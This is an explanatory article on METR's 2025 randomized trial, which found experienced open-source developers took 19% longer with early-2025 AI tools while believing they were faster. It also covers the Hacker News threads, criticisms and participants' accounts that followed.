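# The Hacker News debate over METR's 2025 study of AI and developer productivity

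## The trial and the Hacker News threads about it

In the first half of 2025, sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source software projects, with a coin flip deciding whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer, on average, on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) published these results on 10 July in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Within hours people were arguing about them on Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site that belongs to the startup investor Y Combinator and draws mostly programmers.

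METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and possible risks of AI systems, ran the trial partly to learn when AI might start to speed up AI research itself. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in a blog post that Beth Barnes, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, founded METR.

Becker and colleagues list six earlier studies of AI and programming, all of which, unlike the trial, reported gains. In one of them, from 2023, programmers with the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot built a simple web server in 56% less time. The result also seemed to conflict with METR's own work. Its researchers had shown earlier in 2025 that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours, and were improving fast. METR (2025) acknowledged this tension in an August note on how it had worded the finding. The trial also found a perception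 gap, the difference between the time developers thought AI had saved them and the measured effect. Many readers of Hacker News used the same kinds of tools and felt faster for it, as had the sixteen developers in the trial.

### How the trial worked

METR wanted developers who knew their code thoroughly, and looked for them through professional networks, on Reddit forums and among active contributors to popular GitHub repositories (projects' stores of code). Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey, METR narrowed them to about twenty, and several dropped out early. METR also discarded the work of two people whose projects had stopped development and one who had cheated widely in the first batch of tasks. The sixteen who remained typically had more than a decade of experience as software engineers. On average, they had worked on their repository for five years and made 1,500 commits,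 or saved changes, to it.

On average, the repositories were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code and 23,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them. They included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and jsdom, which imitates a web browser in JavaScript. The typical project had far fewer stars than the average, since nine of the fourteen had fewer than 10,000. The best known, Hugging Face's Transformers library, had 147,000 but supplied only two of the 246 tasks. Most of the projects had a large body of old code and strict standards for new code.

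Each developer drew up a list of real work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR asked for tasks of no more than two hours and had developers split up longer ones; the completed tasks took two hours on average. For every task the developer wrote down two forecasts, one of the time it would take with AI and one of the time without. Only then did METR assign it by a simulated coin flip, which produced 136 completed AI-allowed tasks and 110 AI-disallowed ones. (For 25 early tasks METR used a different random procedure. Leaving them out changes the result from 19% to 20% longer.)

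In METR's trial, developers described each task before anyone knew whether AI would be available for it. This was the main advance on earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code, commits or pull requests (proposed changes to a project). AI can raise all of those counts without more work getting done, because it tends to write longer code and makes it easy to split one change into several.

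Developers could use any AI tools, or none, on AI-allowed tasks. In the screen recordings that METR examined in detail, they used none on about 16% of these tasks. On AI-disallowed tasks, they could use ordinary search engines but not generative AI, not even autocomplete that runs on a language model. The trial therefore compares being allowed to use AI with not being allowed to. Developers who judged well when to use AI should never have lost time by having the option, which is partly why a slowdown was surprising.

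Most developers who used AI used it through Cursor Pro, a variant of Microsoft's VS Code editor with a chat window and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. They mainly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. METR provided subscriptions and gave each developer a half-hour call that included basic training. Of the developers, 93% had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor, and commenters repeatedly cited the 44% figure in the arguments that followed.

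For each task, developers reported how many minutes they actively worked before submitting the pull request and how many they spent on changes after another contributor reviewed it. Time spent waiting for a reviewer did not count. They also recorded their screens, which let METR check the reported times. METR paid them $150 an hour in both conditions. It considered a bonus for each finished task but decided against it because that might have led developers to make their tasks smaller or lower their standards.

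Dividing the average time on AI-allowed tasks by the average on the others gives a slowdown of 34%, well above the published figure. The coin flips had happened to put slightly bigger tasks in the AI-allowed group: developers had forecast 116 minutes without AI for those, against 106 for the rest. To correct for this the researchers fitted a regression:

log(time) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

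"AI allowed" is 1 or 0, so β measures the difference AI made between tasks that developers expected to take equally long. The expression e^β − 1 converts β to a percentage; a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The forecast works as a control because developers gave it before the coin flip, so its result could not influence them.

### The numbers

METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy. The experts knew the trial's design, the repositories involved and how much experience the developers had with AI, but their predictions were further off than the developers' own.

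| Whose figure | Change in time when AI is allowed | For a task of 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | 19% longer | 119 minutes |

On average, developers expected a task that would take 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. Afterward they thought it had taken 80 minutes, but it had actually taken 119. These times only illustrate the averages, since nobody did the same task twice.

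The measured effect is much less precise than a single figure suggests. In a later update, METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer, so the data are compatible with a true average that could be anywhere from 102 to 139 minutes for the 100-minute task. That interval applies to the average effect, not to individual developers. Becker and colleagues estimated that three quarters of the sixteen developers slowed down and that some of the others worked faster with AI.

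The lower end of that interval is close to no effect, but it is still far from the 20% saving that developers believed they had made. METR therefore regarded the perception gap as the more robust of its two findings and the more likely to hold in other settings. Its staff considered basing the main chart's title on the words "Developers Overestimate Speedup". They chose "AI Slows Down Developers", with qualifications added, because they trusted the measurement and thought the softer wording would understate it. METR added that many of its researchers expect rapid progress in AI, and that playing down a slowdown would mislead readers if those expectations turned out to be wrong. That reason is respectable, but the choice put the statistically weaker finding in the headline.

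### What METR said the trial does not show

METR expected people to overgeneralize, and the paper includes a table of conclusions that its evidence does not support. The researchers did not claim that their sixteen developers represented most programmers, or that AI fails to speed up many or most of them. They studied only software development. They did not rule out a speedup on these same projects from better use of existing tools, such as more careful prompting or letting models generate far more text before answering. They wrote that developers with much more practice might also see a speedup. They also thought the results were consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

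Finally, the researchers warned that it was quite possible later models would speed up developers in exactly this setting. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus. The researchers already had early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a required change by themselves, but left out tests and documentation. The 19% slowdown measures the effect of early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their projects very well. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than the trial had estimated.

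### The July threads

The main Hacker News thread (item 44522772) opened on 10 July, when the user dheerajvs posted a link to METR's summary of the trial. Three hours later it had 290 points, which reflect readers' votes, and 164 comments, according to a copy of the front page on the mirror site frontpage. Eleven days after the thread opened, a reader gave the totals as 771 points and 487 comments in a later discussion that frontpage also preserves. HN Buddy's *Daily Digest* (2025), a newsletter about the site, listed the thread first for the day, above the launch of the AI model Grok 4.

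Nate Rush, who had designed and led the project with Joel Becker, was one of the people answering questions there. Posting as narush (2025), he wrote at least sixteen comments in the main thread by the following morning. Some only pointed to the relevant appendix, while others conceded points or promised to release the anonymized data. One was a long reply to Willison, who had suggested that the slowdown reflected inexperience with AI tools and would fade with practice. Willison repeated this explanation on his blog two days later.

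A second large thread, *AI coding tools can reduce productivity* (2025), began late on 10 July and had 253 points and 248 comments in a copy from 12 July. It linked to Steve Newman's essay about the trial, *Not So Fast* (2025), whose subtitle began with the developers' overestimates. The paper's acknowledgements thank Newman for close review and support. Outside Hacker News, the engineer Sean Goedecke, a frequent critic of research on AI, published *METR's AI productivity study is really good* the day after the trial appeared. He praised the trial partly because METR had tested current tools, while many studies still relied on much older models.

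On 14 July the discussion resumed with an essay by John Whiles, "AI slows down open source developers. Peter Naur can teach us why" (item 44560740). A stored copy of that thread shows 363 points and 216 comments. Whiles argued that current AI tools would generally slow down people who know what they are doing on a project they understand, and used the ideas of the computer scientist Peter Naur to explain why. Rush posted five comments there in under an hour. He liked the essay but objected to its title, and offered a longer one that specified "Early-2025 AI" and "experienced" developers and credited Naur with explaining "one specific factor". He admitted that his version was "less of a catchy-title". He also reminded readers that the trial measured one point in time, and that a single month of improvements to models and tools could already have changed the answer.

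News coverage led to a few more threads, all much smaller. One followed a report in Ars Technica (item 44574465). Another, on 21 July, followed a report by the software news site InfoQ and reached 26 points in the copy on frontpage. A reader there declined to judge the trial before learning who funded METR. Another quoted METR's statement that it is funded by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses free computing credits. The first reader asked whether anyone should take an organization's word about its own funding.

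## Criticisms of the method and the author's replies

### Practice with the tools

In the main thread, Willison (2025) blamed the slowdown on inexperience, because 56% of the developers had never used Cursor and the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience on it had worked faster with AI. He inferred that most participants were at the start of a steep learning curve, where people lose time fitting a new tool into old habits.

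Rush replied with five points:

1. Some earlier studies found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools, so inexperience does not explain why METR's result differed.
2. More than 90% of the developers had prompted language models before. Until the result came in, prompting was the only skill that most outside reviewers had worried about, and people generally thought Cursor easy to pick up for anyone who knew VS Code.
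3. Developers with a great deal of AI experience might have become worse at working without it, which would inflate the measured benefit.
4. METR had told the expert forecasters how experienced the developers were, and they still predicted large savings.
5. Some skills may come only after hundreds of hours of use, and the trial could not test for that.

His first point is the strongest, but it overlooks a difference in the tasks. The earlier studies that timed fixed tasks had used small, self-contained ones. One commenter replied that a model may do well on an easy task even with a clumsy prompt, while results in a large codebase depend heavily on how well the developer directs it. Inexperience could therefore have hindered METR's developers more than it hindered earlier subjects. The fourth point shows only that experts did not foresee a steep learning curve. They had reason to consider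 one, because METR had told them that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor, according to a passage in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The true figure was 44%.

Becker and colleagues looked for a learning effect in several ways. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who had not. Excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks for each developer hardly changed the slowdown. The slowdown also did not clearly shrink over a developer's first 50 hours with Cursor. METR's staff thought the developers used the tool about as well as the staff did.

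These checks make it unlikely that the developers lacked a basic skill they could have learned in a few days. They cannot detect the months-long learning curve that several commenters described. Eight tasks amount to roughly 16 hours of work. Only nine of the sixteen developers completed more than eight AI-allowed tasks, so leaving out each developer's first eight leaves only 29 of the 136.

The result from the one experienced Cursor user was also weak evidence. That developer's tasks took about 25% less time with AI. After the paper appeared, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer had been slower with AI. With both included, the estimated effect for the most experienced group changes from a 25% reduction in time to roughly zero.

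Other commenters had already offered a different explanation for the faster developer's result: long reliance on AI had made this person worse at working without it. The trial could not distinguish this from a real gain in speed with AI. Suppose a developer once needed 100 minutes for a task, with or without AI, but after a year of heavy AI use needs 130 minutes without it and still 100 with it. A trial would now show AI cutting the time by 23%, although the developer works no faster with AI than before. To separate the two explanations, METR would have needed a record of how fast the developer worked before starting to use AI.

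Rush thought no group of developers would be neutral. People new to AI might make the tools look worse than they are, and people who had only ever programmed with AI might make them look better. He described these as separate questions, both worth studying. A learning curve could still explain the slowdown if the tools take very long practice to master, but the trial provides little evidence for this.

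### Sixteen people and 246 tasks

Many readers thought sixteen developers were too few. The study team replied in the main thread that most of the study's statistical power came from the number of tasks. Because METR randomized each task separately, nearly every developer did a fair number of tasks with AI allowed and a fair number without, so a naturally slow programmer lengthened the times in both conditions. The developers' forecasts reduced the noise further by accounting for the size of each task. The data were then sufficient to estimate an average effect and barely sufficient to distinguish it from zero.

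The study gave very little information about any one developer. Developers averaged about 7.5 tasks in each condition, and their totals ranged from two to 28. By a rough calculation from the published confidence interval, if AI made a developer's tasks take exactly 19% longer, an estimate from 7.5 tasks per condition could easily fall anywhere between 36% shorter and 122% longer. If AI had that same effect on all sixteen developers, chance alone would make four or five of them look faster with AI, and METR's estimates showed four who did. The apparent speedup among a quarter of the developers, which Willison cited, is therefore no evidence that some of them had mastered the tools.

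Commenters misread the confidence interval in the thread that jwhiles opened with *AI slows down open source developers. Peter Naur can teach us why*. The user gjsman-1000 wrote that the developers were "0% more productive at best, and 40% less productive at worst". Those figures are close to the ends of the interval for the average effect, but the estimates for individual developers vary much more widely in both directions.

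In the same thread, rosspackard objected that a few unusual tasks could swing the headline figure. This is fair, because the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The five busiest developers also supplied 112 of the 246 tasks. Becker and colleagues recalculated the interval in several ways. Allowing for similarities among tasks by the same developer made little difference. Repeatedly redrawing a random set of developers, and then a random set of their tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval, which could well reach zero.

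The right interval depends on the question. The number of tasks matters most when estimating the effect on these sixteen developers, but an estimate for experienced open-source developers in general rests on a sample of sixteen people whom METR did not choose at random. Ben Recht (2025), who read the appendix for his blog, went further and called the error bars "made up". But he objects to nearly all such intervals outside a clear regulatory rulebook, so his complaint is more about common statistical practice than about METR.

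Even a small and imperfect trial can rule out very large effects. The user rossdavidh made a similar point when ColinWright brought the subject back to Hacker News in *Are Developers Out of a Job?* Having just heard an experienced developer estimate a tenfold gain from AI, rossdavidh argued that if such estimates were right, even a flawed study would have found some improvement. A tenfold gain would cut a 100-minute task to ten minutes, and none of the weaknesses commenters identified could plausibly hide an effect that large. However, the argument applies only to work like the trial's, and it does not rebut a claim of a 10% gain.

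### Whether the trial forced people to use AI

One reader of the main thread suspected that METR had told developers to complete tasks with AI, whether or not the tasks suited it. Rush replied that AI was optional and that developers had not used it in roughly 16% of recordings. In the thread by jwhiles, rosspackard complained that developers "weren't allowed to pick which tasks they used the AI on", and davidcbc made the same correction.

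The 16% figure is rough because it represents only about seven tasks out of 44 recordings, and METR's staff had labelled the shorter recordings first. They also found AI use in three of 54 recordings of AI-disallowed tasks. Such lapses would shrink any measured difference between the two conditions, whether a slowdown or a speedup.

Developers were allowed to skip AI, but they may not have behaved as they normally would, because they knew METR was studying it. Pay and screen recording were the same in both conditions, so they would distort the comparison only if they affected AI-allowed tasks differently. The most obvious way they could do so is by leading developers to overuse AI, and several developers told METR that the experiment had sometimes led them to use AI unproductively.

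Becker and colleagues asked the developers afterwards whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. They describe the result inconsistently, reporting no clear effect in the paper's text and a "similar slowdown" in its summary table, but writing in the chart's caption that developers who experimented or used AI as much as possible slowed down more. The groups were so small that this difference may be due to chance, and METR lists overuse among the factors whose effect it could not determine. Rush also acknowledged in the main thread that the researchers could not rule it out.

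### The choice and order of tasks

The coin flip ensured a fair comparison among the submitted tasks, but developers chose which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a LessWrong post, one participant reported holding back work that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have saved more time, because they were hard to write up as neat tasks. If others did the same, the trial underestimated the value of AI across all their work, even if it measured the submitted tasks correctly.

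Commenters suspected a similar bias towards easy tasks that the developers already knew how to do. Rush agreed that the tasks came from the smaller end of the developers' usual work, but thought it was unclear whether this favoured the AI or the humans. Small, well-defined tasks suit both language models and experts who can finish them from memory.

Recht's main concern, as Rush summarized it, was the order of the tasks. METR assigned them in batches, and developers then chose which to do first, knowing which ones allowed AI. Someone who expected work without AI to be harder might do it in the morning and leave the AI-allowed tasks for the afternoon, when they were tired. Those tasks would then take longer even if AI helped. One task can also affect another, because fixing a bug teaches a developer about the surrounding code and so shortens the next fix there. This makes the condition used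 for the second task look faster. Developers sometimes worked on several tasks at once, which makes this effect more likely.

Rush called this "a valid concern". METR had no evidence for or against it. Becker and colleagues said no developer reported ordering tasks this way, but they had not observed anyone's whole working day. Recht had suggested publishing a file that gave the developer, condition and time taken for each task, and Rush promised to release roughly that within the week. Those three columns would help people check the statistics, but a test for order effects also needs each task's start time. METR had used the date of the first commit to break down its results by month, so it could have attempted at least a rough test, but the paper's discussion of task order does not include one.

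Unfinished tasks could also have biased the comparison. If developers gave up more readily on hard tasks when they could not use AI, the remaining AI-disallowed tasks would be easier and AI would look worse. Developers failed to finish seven AI-disallowed tasks and six AI-allowed ones. Those who finished everything still took 21% longer with AI, so these 13 tasks cannot explain the result. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the tasks proved too hard. For those, METR relied on the developers' assurance that AI had not influenced their decisions and on its own review of the tasks.

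### Time, quality and total output

Another of rosspackard's complaints was that developers had reported their own times. But for tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' reports.

In the thread by jwhiles, omnicognate doubted that any single number, including time, could capture a developer's productivity. Rush agreed that time was only one measure, but defended the study's use of it because many developers, himself included, have time in mind when they think about how AI affects their work.

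Some readers suggested that the extra time might have produced better code. Others suspected that AI had made the code worse and left problems for later. The study team replied in the main thread that it saw no drop in the quality of pull requests. The developers knew their projects' standards, and the median task needed only about a minute of work after review. Becker and colleagues report that work after review averaged 15 minutes for AI-allowed tasks and 9 minutes for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The measured times included this work, so the 19% slowdown already includes any extra work that reviewers demanded.

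The study did not account for bugs that surfaced months later or code that proved hard to maintain, and METR did not have anyone grade the code without knowing how it was produced. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time on AI-allowed tasks, but that difference could be due to chance. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the rest, which is some evidence against the idea that developers took longer because they were doing more.

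None of the authors seems to have answered the point that running several agents at once might increase the total amount of finished work even if each task takes longer. One commenter in the main thread reported keeping about three projects going, with agents working alone for five to 20 minutes at a time. Another noted that a 20% increase in time per task would matter little if a developer completed twice as many tasks.

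Doing other work while waiting for AI could not have changed the 2025 result by much, because developers in the labelled recordings spent only about 4% of their time waiting. But the objection grows stronger as agents work alone for longer, because the time a task takes then differs more from the time a developer spends attending to it. A trial that randomly allows or forbids AI for each task suits developers who handle one task at a time. To measure total output, researchers would have to allow or forbid AI for whole weeks or whole teams, and would still need a way to count finished work that AI cannot inflate.

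### The criticisms of February 2026

Seven months later, in February 2026, a commenter (item 47114809) called the trial seriously flawed and gave five reasons, citing an essay by the psychologist Cat Hicks. The blog post *No Satisfaction* (2025) had already praised her explanation of the flaws in METR's method. Two of the five reasons raise new points that can be checked against the paper.

The commenter first claimed that the slowdown depended on the type of task, and that AI possibly sped up unfamiliar work and tasks that required documentation. Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern, but they describe a smaller slowdown on unfamiliar work, not a speedup. Before the coin flip, developers had rated how familiar each task was and how much reference material they would need. They slowed down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do largely from memory. However, METR has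 these ratings only for the second half of the tasks, and it chose the cutoffs to make the groups roughly equal in size. The researchers call the evidence moderate and warn that the trial was too small to compare many subgroups reliably.

The commenter added that this pattern matched the developers' own reports. Another result supports that, since AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, at least 33%. They were wrong about the overall effect but had some sense of where AI would help more.

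The second claim was that METR was comparing two different things, because developers had forecast the effect for each task but judged it only once afterwards. This is correct. The later estimate came from one exit survey question, which asked for a single number covering the whole experiment, for example 2 if AI had made the developer twice as fast or 0.5 if half as fast. The exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task.

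The mismatch weakens the common reading that experience barely changed the developers' minds because their estimate only moved from 24% to 20%. The different questions could explain some of that small change, or some of the apparent stability. But the mismatch barely affects the perception gap, because the survey question covered the same completed tasks as the measurement. A developer who had noticed a slowdown could have entered a number below 1.

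The other three reasons are weaker. METR deliberately set no rules about which AI tools to use or how much, because it wanted to measure ordinary use. The claim that the one experienced developer got a big boost leaves out the second developer's corrected hours. The claim that the study "isn't an RCT" (randomized controlled trial) is wrong, because METR randomly assigned tasks, though not people, to the two conditions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, counts METR's study as the first independent randomized trial among the studies it covers.

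### Rush's warning about single causes

In both large threads, Rush warned that when a result is surprising, it is easy to read the paper, find one factor that resonates and decide that it explains everything. He guessed that "there is no one factor", and counted at least five likely contributors and at least nine that METR could not rule out.

The current version of the paper lists 21 factors, ten of them unresolved. The original abstract, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces, mentioned 20. Judging by the section numbers Rush cited in July, the added factor is recruitment bias. Developers who rely heavily on AI may have refused to join a trial that would take it away for half of their tasks.

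| METR's judgment | Factors |
|---|---|
| Likely to contribute (5) | Too much optimism about AI; familiarity with the code; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; larger tasks when AI was available; task order; bias in recruitment; trading speed for ease; poor first drafts of pull requests; below-average skill with AI; waiting for AI; failure to get the best out of the models |
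| Unlikely to contribute (6) | Unfamiliar editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; the measure of time; the statistical method; outdated models |

None of the five likely contributors to the slowdown is a possible fault of the experiment, though the first five entries in the "unclear" row are. This supports METR's view that the slowdown was mostly real, but Becker and colleagues call the whole analysis speculative because it relies heavily on interviews and small subgroups.

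Two days after proposing the learning curve as an explanation, Willison wrote that Rush was right and that jumping to a single factor was "shallow and unproductive". He then admitted he could not resist doing it again, this time choosing the developers' deep knowledge of their own code.

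## Developers' own experience and why it misled them

### Where developers said AI helped

Willison's second guess matched what many programmers in the threads said about their own work. They reported large gains on unfamiliar or new code, and small gains or losses on mature code they knew well.

The user nico described large gains from AI in the first days on a new codebase. Vegenoid correctly replied that METR had not studied this kind of work, since it had chosen developers who knew their code thoroughly. Another commenter found AI good at helping them navigate unfamiliar code, but not much help with code they knew very well.

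Some of the most striking claims were about small new projects. One commenter had made a dozen personal tools in two months, most of them in under an hour, and thought each would easily have taken a day by hand. Someone who does not program for a living built a web project in 20 minutes and put it online through Cloudflare, a hosting service they had never used. Others valued AI for one-off scripts and for boilerplate, the repetitive code that many programs need.

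But AI did not always help on new projects. One developer regularly enters game jams, where people build a game in a few days, and is on a team that places in the top 100 of the Ludum Dare jam. Every game is a new project, and the team uses Unity, a popular engine that models should handle well. The developer tries AI each time and is still a lot faster by hand, because most of the output is almost correct but unusable. For the team's latest game, the model could not suggest rope physics simple enough to code in three hours. Whether a project is new may therefore matter less than whether the work resembles common code and whether there is time to fix nearly correct output.

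Reports about mature code also varied. The developer of txtai, an open-source project, used no AI-generated code. Another commenter delegated heavily to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on mature codebases, and thought expertise helped because an expert knows exactly how to specify a task. This commenter worked on something else while the agent ran, so even if their total output rose, that would not contradict METR's result for single tasks.

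### Whiles's essay and Naur's theory

John Whiles, who posts as jwhiles, drew on Naur (1985) to explain why expertise might make AI less useful. *Programming as Theory Building* argues that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory, or working understanding, of how a program solves the problem at hand, rather than to produce the program itself. A program dies, in Naur's terms, when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, but nobody can respond intelligently to requests to change it. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory.

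METR's developers had unusually good theories of their projects, and the models had no access to them. A developer could write parts of the theory into a prompt, but Whiles thought this was slow and certain to lose something. He compared it to leaving a sitter written instructions for putting a baby to bed, then coming home to find the sitter has taken the crying baby for a walk. People notice such misunderstandings and adjust, but he thought current models never ask clarifying questions and cannot really learn. Experts who hand work to them therefore give up their main advantage.

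Some of the trial's participants described the same problem. One told Becker and colleagues that AI behaved like a new contributor and put edits in the wrong place. Another mentioned a line that has to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. Developers know what data will pass through the code, but the model lacks this context, which is hard to explain in a prompt. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and every developer reported having to modify AI code.

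An expert who knows the code well may already work so fast that AI has little time to save. That would shrink the benefit towards zero, but would not by itself make tasks take longer. For a slowdown, developers must also lose time correcting output that lacks their knowledge of the code, and must keep using AI despite the loss. Naur's idea covers only the time lost to corrections. Whiles's argument therefore also depends on developers not noticing that they were slower, and he wrote that he had no particular explanation for why they didn't.

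In the essay's thread, Rush objected that familiarity was one factor among several, and Whiles conceded the point. The essay's conclusion about people who understand their projects is also broader than a trial of sixteen developers can support.

Whiles expected different results at companies where the original programmers left long ago, because AI can read an unfamiliar codebase faster than a person can and often produce a change that works. He admitted he had no data on this. By Naur's definition, many of these programs are already dead, and AI would let companies keep modifying them without reviving them. Whiles doubted that programmers who delegate their work to AI would ever build a theory of their own.

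A commenter in the main thread described how a developer can do two months of work on a new project in a weekend, then get stuck, having learned nothing about the code while the model's additions got steadily worse. If this is common, developers who report gains in the first days of a project haven't yet run into the problems that follow.

### What the success stories can prove

The user blake1 argued that the success stories in the threads did not answer the trial's central finding. METR's developers had success stories too, and believed AI had cut their time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%. Another user, davidclark, asked how accurate people's "it would have taken me" estimates are, since most claims of saved time depend on them.

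In METR's trial, Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between developers' forecasts and the actual times for the AI-disallowed tasks, where 1 would be perfect. The forecasts therefore accounted for about a third (0.59 squared) of the variation in actual times. Developers could usually tell a long task from a short one, but an individual estimate could be far off. An estimate made after the work may be better, because the developer has seen the problem, or worse, if AI handled the part that would have shown how hard the problem was.

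METR's own evidence on familiarity includes developers' estimates of how much time AI saved them. One participant, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time, wrote that the work would have taken three more hours without AI, a figure nobody can check.

Relative to work without AI, tasks in METR's study with AI allowed took about one and a half times as long as developers believed. An error that large could easily turn a supposed gain of 15% or 20% into a loss, and one commenter who offered those figures admitted being unable to measure them. But it would not undo the claim that a tool took one hour instead of eight, because even if the true figure without AI were five and a half hours, the saving would be very large. The error could be greater on unfamiliar work, though, because people have less experience to base an estimate on.

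Some testimony does not depend on estimating time. The person with a dozen small tools said they would not have written them without AI, and the amateur with the web project had a working site. Both claims can hold even if developers misjudge how long their work takes. But these examples show that people can now make more things, which is different from doing their existing work faster.

Another commenter, who trains colleagues to use AI, said their company had measured the rate at which fixes and features passed testing and reached customers, and had found very large gains among people who used the tools well. Records of finished work are better evidence than memory, but the commenter gave no figures, and the people who used AI well may have been more productive to begin with.

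Unfavourable accounts have the same weakness. The game-jam developer had a real deadline but no record of how long the same games would have taken with more or less AI.

### Why slower work felt faster

The developers knew how long their tasks took, and METR calculated the slowdown from times they had logged themselves. Their mistake was in comparing work with AI to work without it. To see a slowdown, a developer would have had to compare a handful of tasks where AI was allowed with a handful of different tasks where it wasn't, and adjust for their difficulty. Even careful record-keeping might not have revealed it, because there were so few tasks and their times varied so much. Expectations and impressions could therefore easily have influenced the developers' answers in the exit survey.

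One explanation is that developers mistook less effort for less time. A commenter suggested that people who are asked how long something took may answer an easier question, such as how alone they felt while doing it. One participant said that work with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests that they got something from it besides speed or still believed it was faster. METR had asked developers to rate their effort from one to five after every task. Those ratings could have tested this explanation directly, but Becker and colleagues do not report them where they discuss it.

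Other commenters thought that constant visible activity feels like progress. The user munificent compared this to a boat, and another commenter compared it to using the navigation app Waze. A driver who leaves a traffic jam for a longer route keeps moving, so the trip may feel faster even if it takes longer. The screen recordings give this idea little support, because developers spent a somewhat larger share of their time with no activity on screen when AI was allowed. However, the recordings cannot show how developers felt while code was appearing on its own.

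Developers may also not have counted the time they spent waiting for AI. METR's breakdown of the recordings allows a rough test of this. Hired labellers marked what developers were doing, to within about ten seconds, and METR analysed 74 usable recordings covering 84 hours.

A commenter in the main thread read approximate figures from a chart of how developers spent their time. When AI was allowed, the share of time spent writing code fell by 15 percentage points, testing by 5, and reading and searching by 8. Prompting AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output took up 20% of the time, and idle time rose by 4 points. The commenter suggested that developers felt they had worked less because they had done less coding, testing and research.

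A follow-up comment noted that these are shares of unequal totals, because the AI-allowed tasks took longer. A drop of 28 percentage points in hands-on work is therefore a smaller drop in minutes. The table converts the shares to minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, assuming that 80 of the 100 minutes are hands-on work.

| Activity | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI allowed |
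|---|---|---|
| Writing code, testing, reading and searching | 80 | 62 |
| Prompting, waiting for and reviewing AI | 0 | 24 |
| Everything else, including idle time and managing Git | 20 | 33 |
| Total | 100 | 119 |

Waiting for AI took only 4% of the time, or about five minutes in this example. A developer who forgot all of it would still remember the task taking 114 minutes, compared with 100 without AI, so uncounted waiting cannot explain the perception gap. Forgetting all 24 minutes spent dealing with AI would leave 95 minutes, a saving of 5%. Only a developer who counted nothing but hands-on work would compare 62 minutes with AI to 80 without and conclude that AI had saved 23%.

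That is close to the 20% that developers reported, but the match may be a coincidence. If hands-on work filled 60 to 90 of the original 100 minutes, it would fall by 16 to 22 minutes, or 18% to 37%. The recordings are also an imperfect sample, because the labellers took the shorter ones first and many developers did not record small changes they made after review. Still, the breakdown suggests how developers could have done noticeably less programming on a task that took them longer.

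### Two participants' accounts

Domenic Denicola, the only active maintainer of jsdom, completed 19 tasks by his own count, working at weekends in March and April 2025. He expected two of the AI-allowed tasks to take 30 minutes and an hour, but each took more than four hours. He wondered whether METR had been unlucky with the coin flips. But he had also misjudged tasks without AI, overestimating some and underestimating others, and he concluded that only the average over many tasks could settle the question.

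When he asked Cursor's agent to write many tests, it ignored conventions that were obvious from neighboring files. He had to check each batch and refine his instructions. Eventually the agent would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong in some bizarre way, and he would have to start a new session.

Models also did badly at turning web standards into code, although those standards are written almost like programs. The models used outdated versions from their training instead of the current text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that isn't in the standard and giving it a made-up value.

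These failures complicate Whiles's explanation. The test conventions were visible in the project and the standards were public, so the AI models did not need Denicola's mental model to follow them. The models were unreliable even when the information was written down, which supports Rush's view that several factors were at work.

Denicola also described his own experience of the perception gap. Getting the agent to do all the work became a kind of game, and for repetitive tasks he found this more fun than writing the code himself, though he did not think it was faster. When he reread the notes he had written after each task, he clearly saw the stumbles and wasted time that his general impression of the work had left out, and the slowdown no longer surprised him.

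Ruby, who works on the code behind the discussion site LessWrong, described losing time in a different way. While a prompt was running, Ruby would look at Facebook or X, and often stayed there long after the AI had finished. Ruby had recently found a setting that rings a bell when a prompt ends, which might save some of that time. Ruby got distracted this way much less during the trial, and Denicola said that the screen recording kept him from drifting away from his work. Ordinary use of AI may therefore involve more distraction than the trial captured, although unrecorded work without AI has its distractions too.

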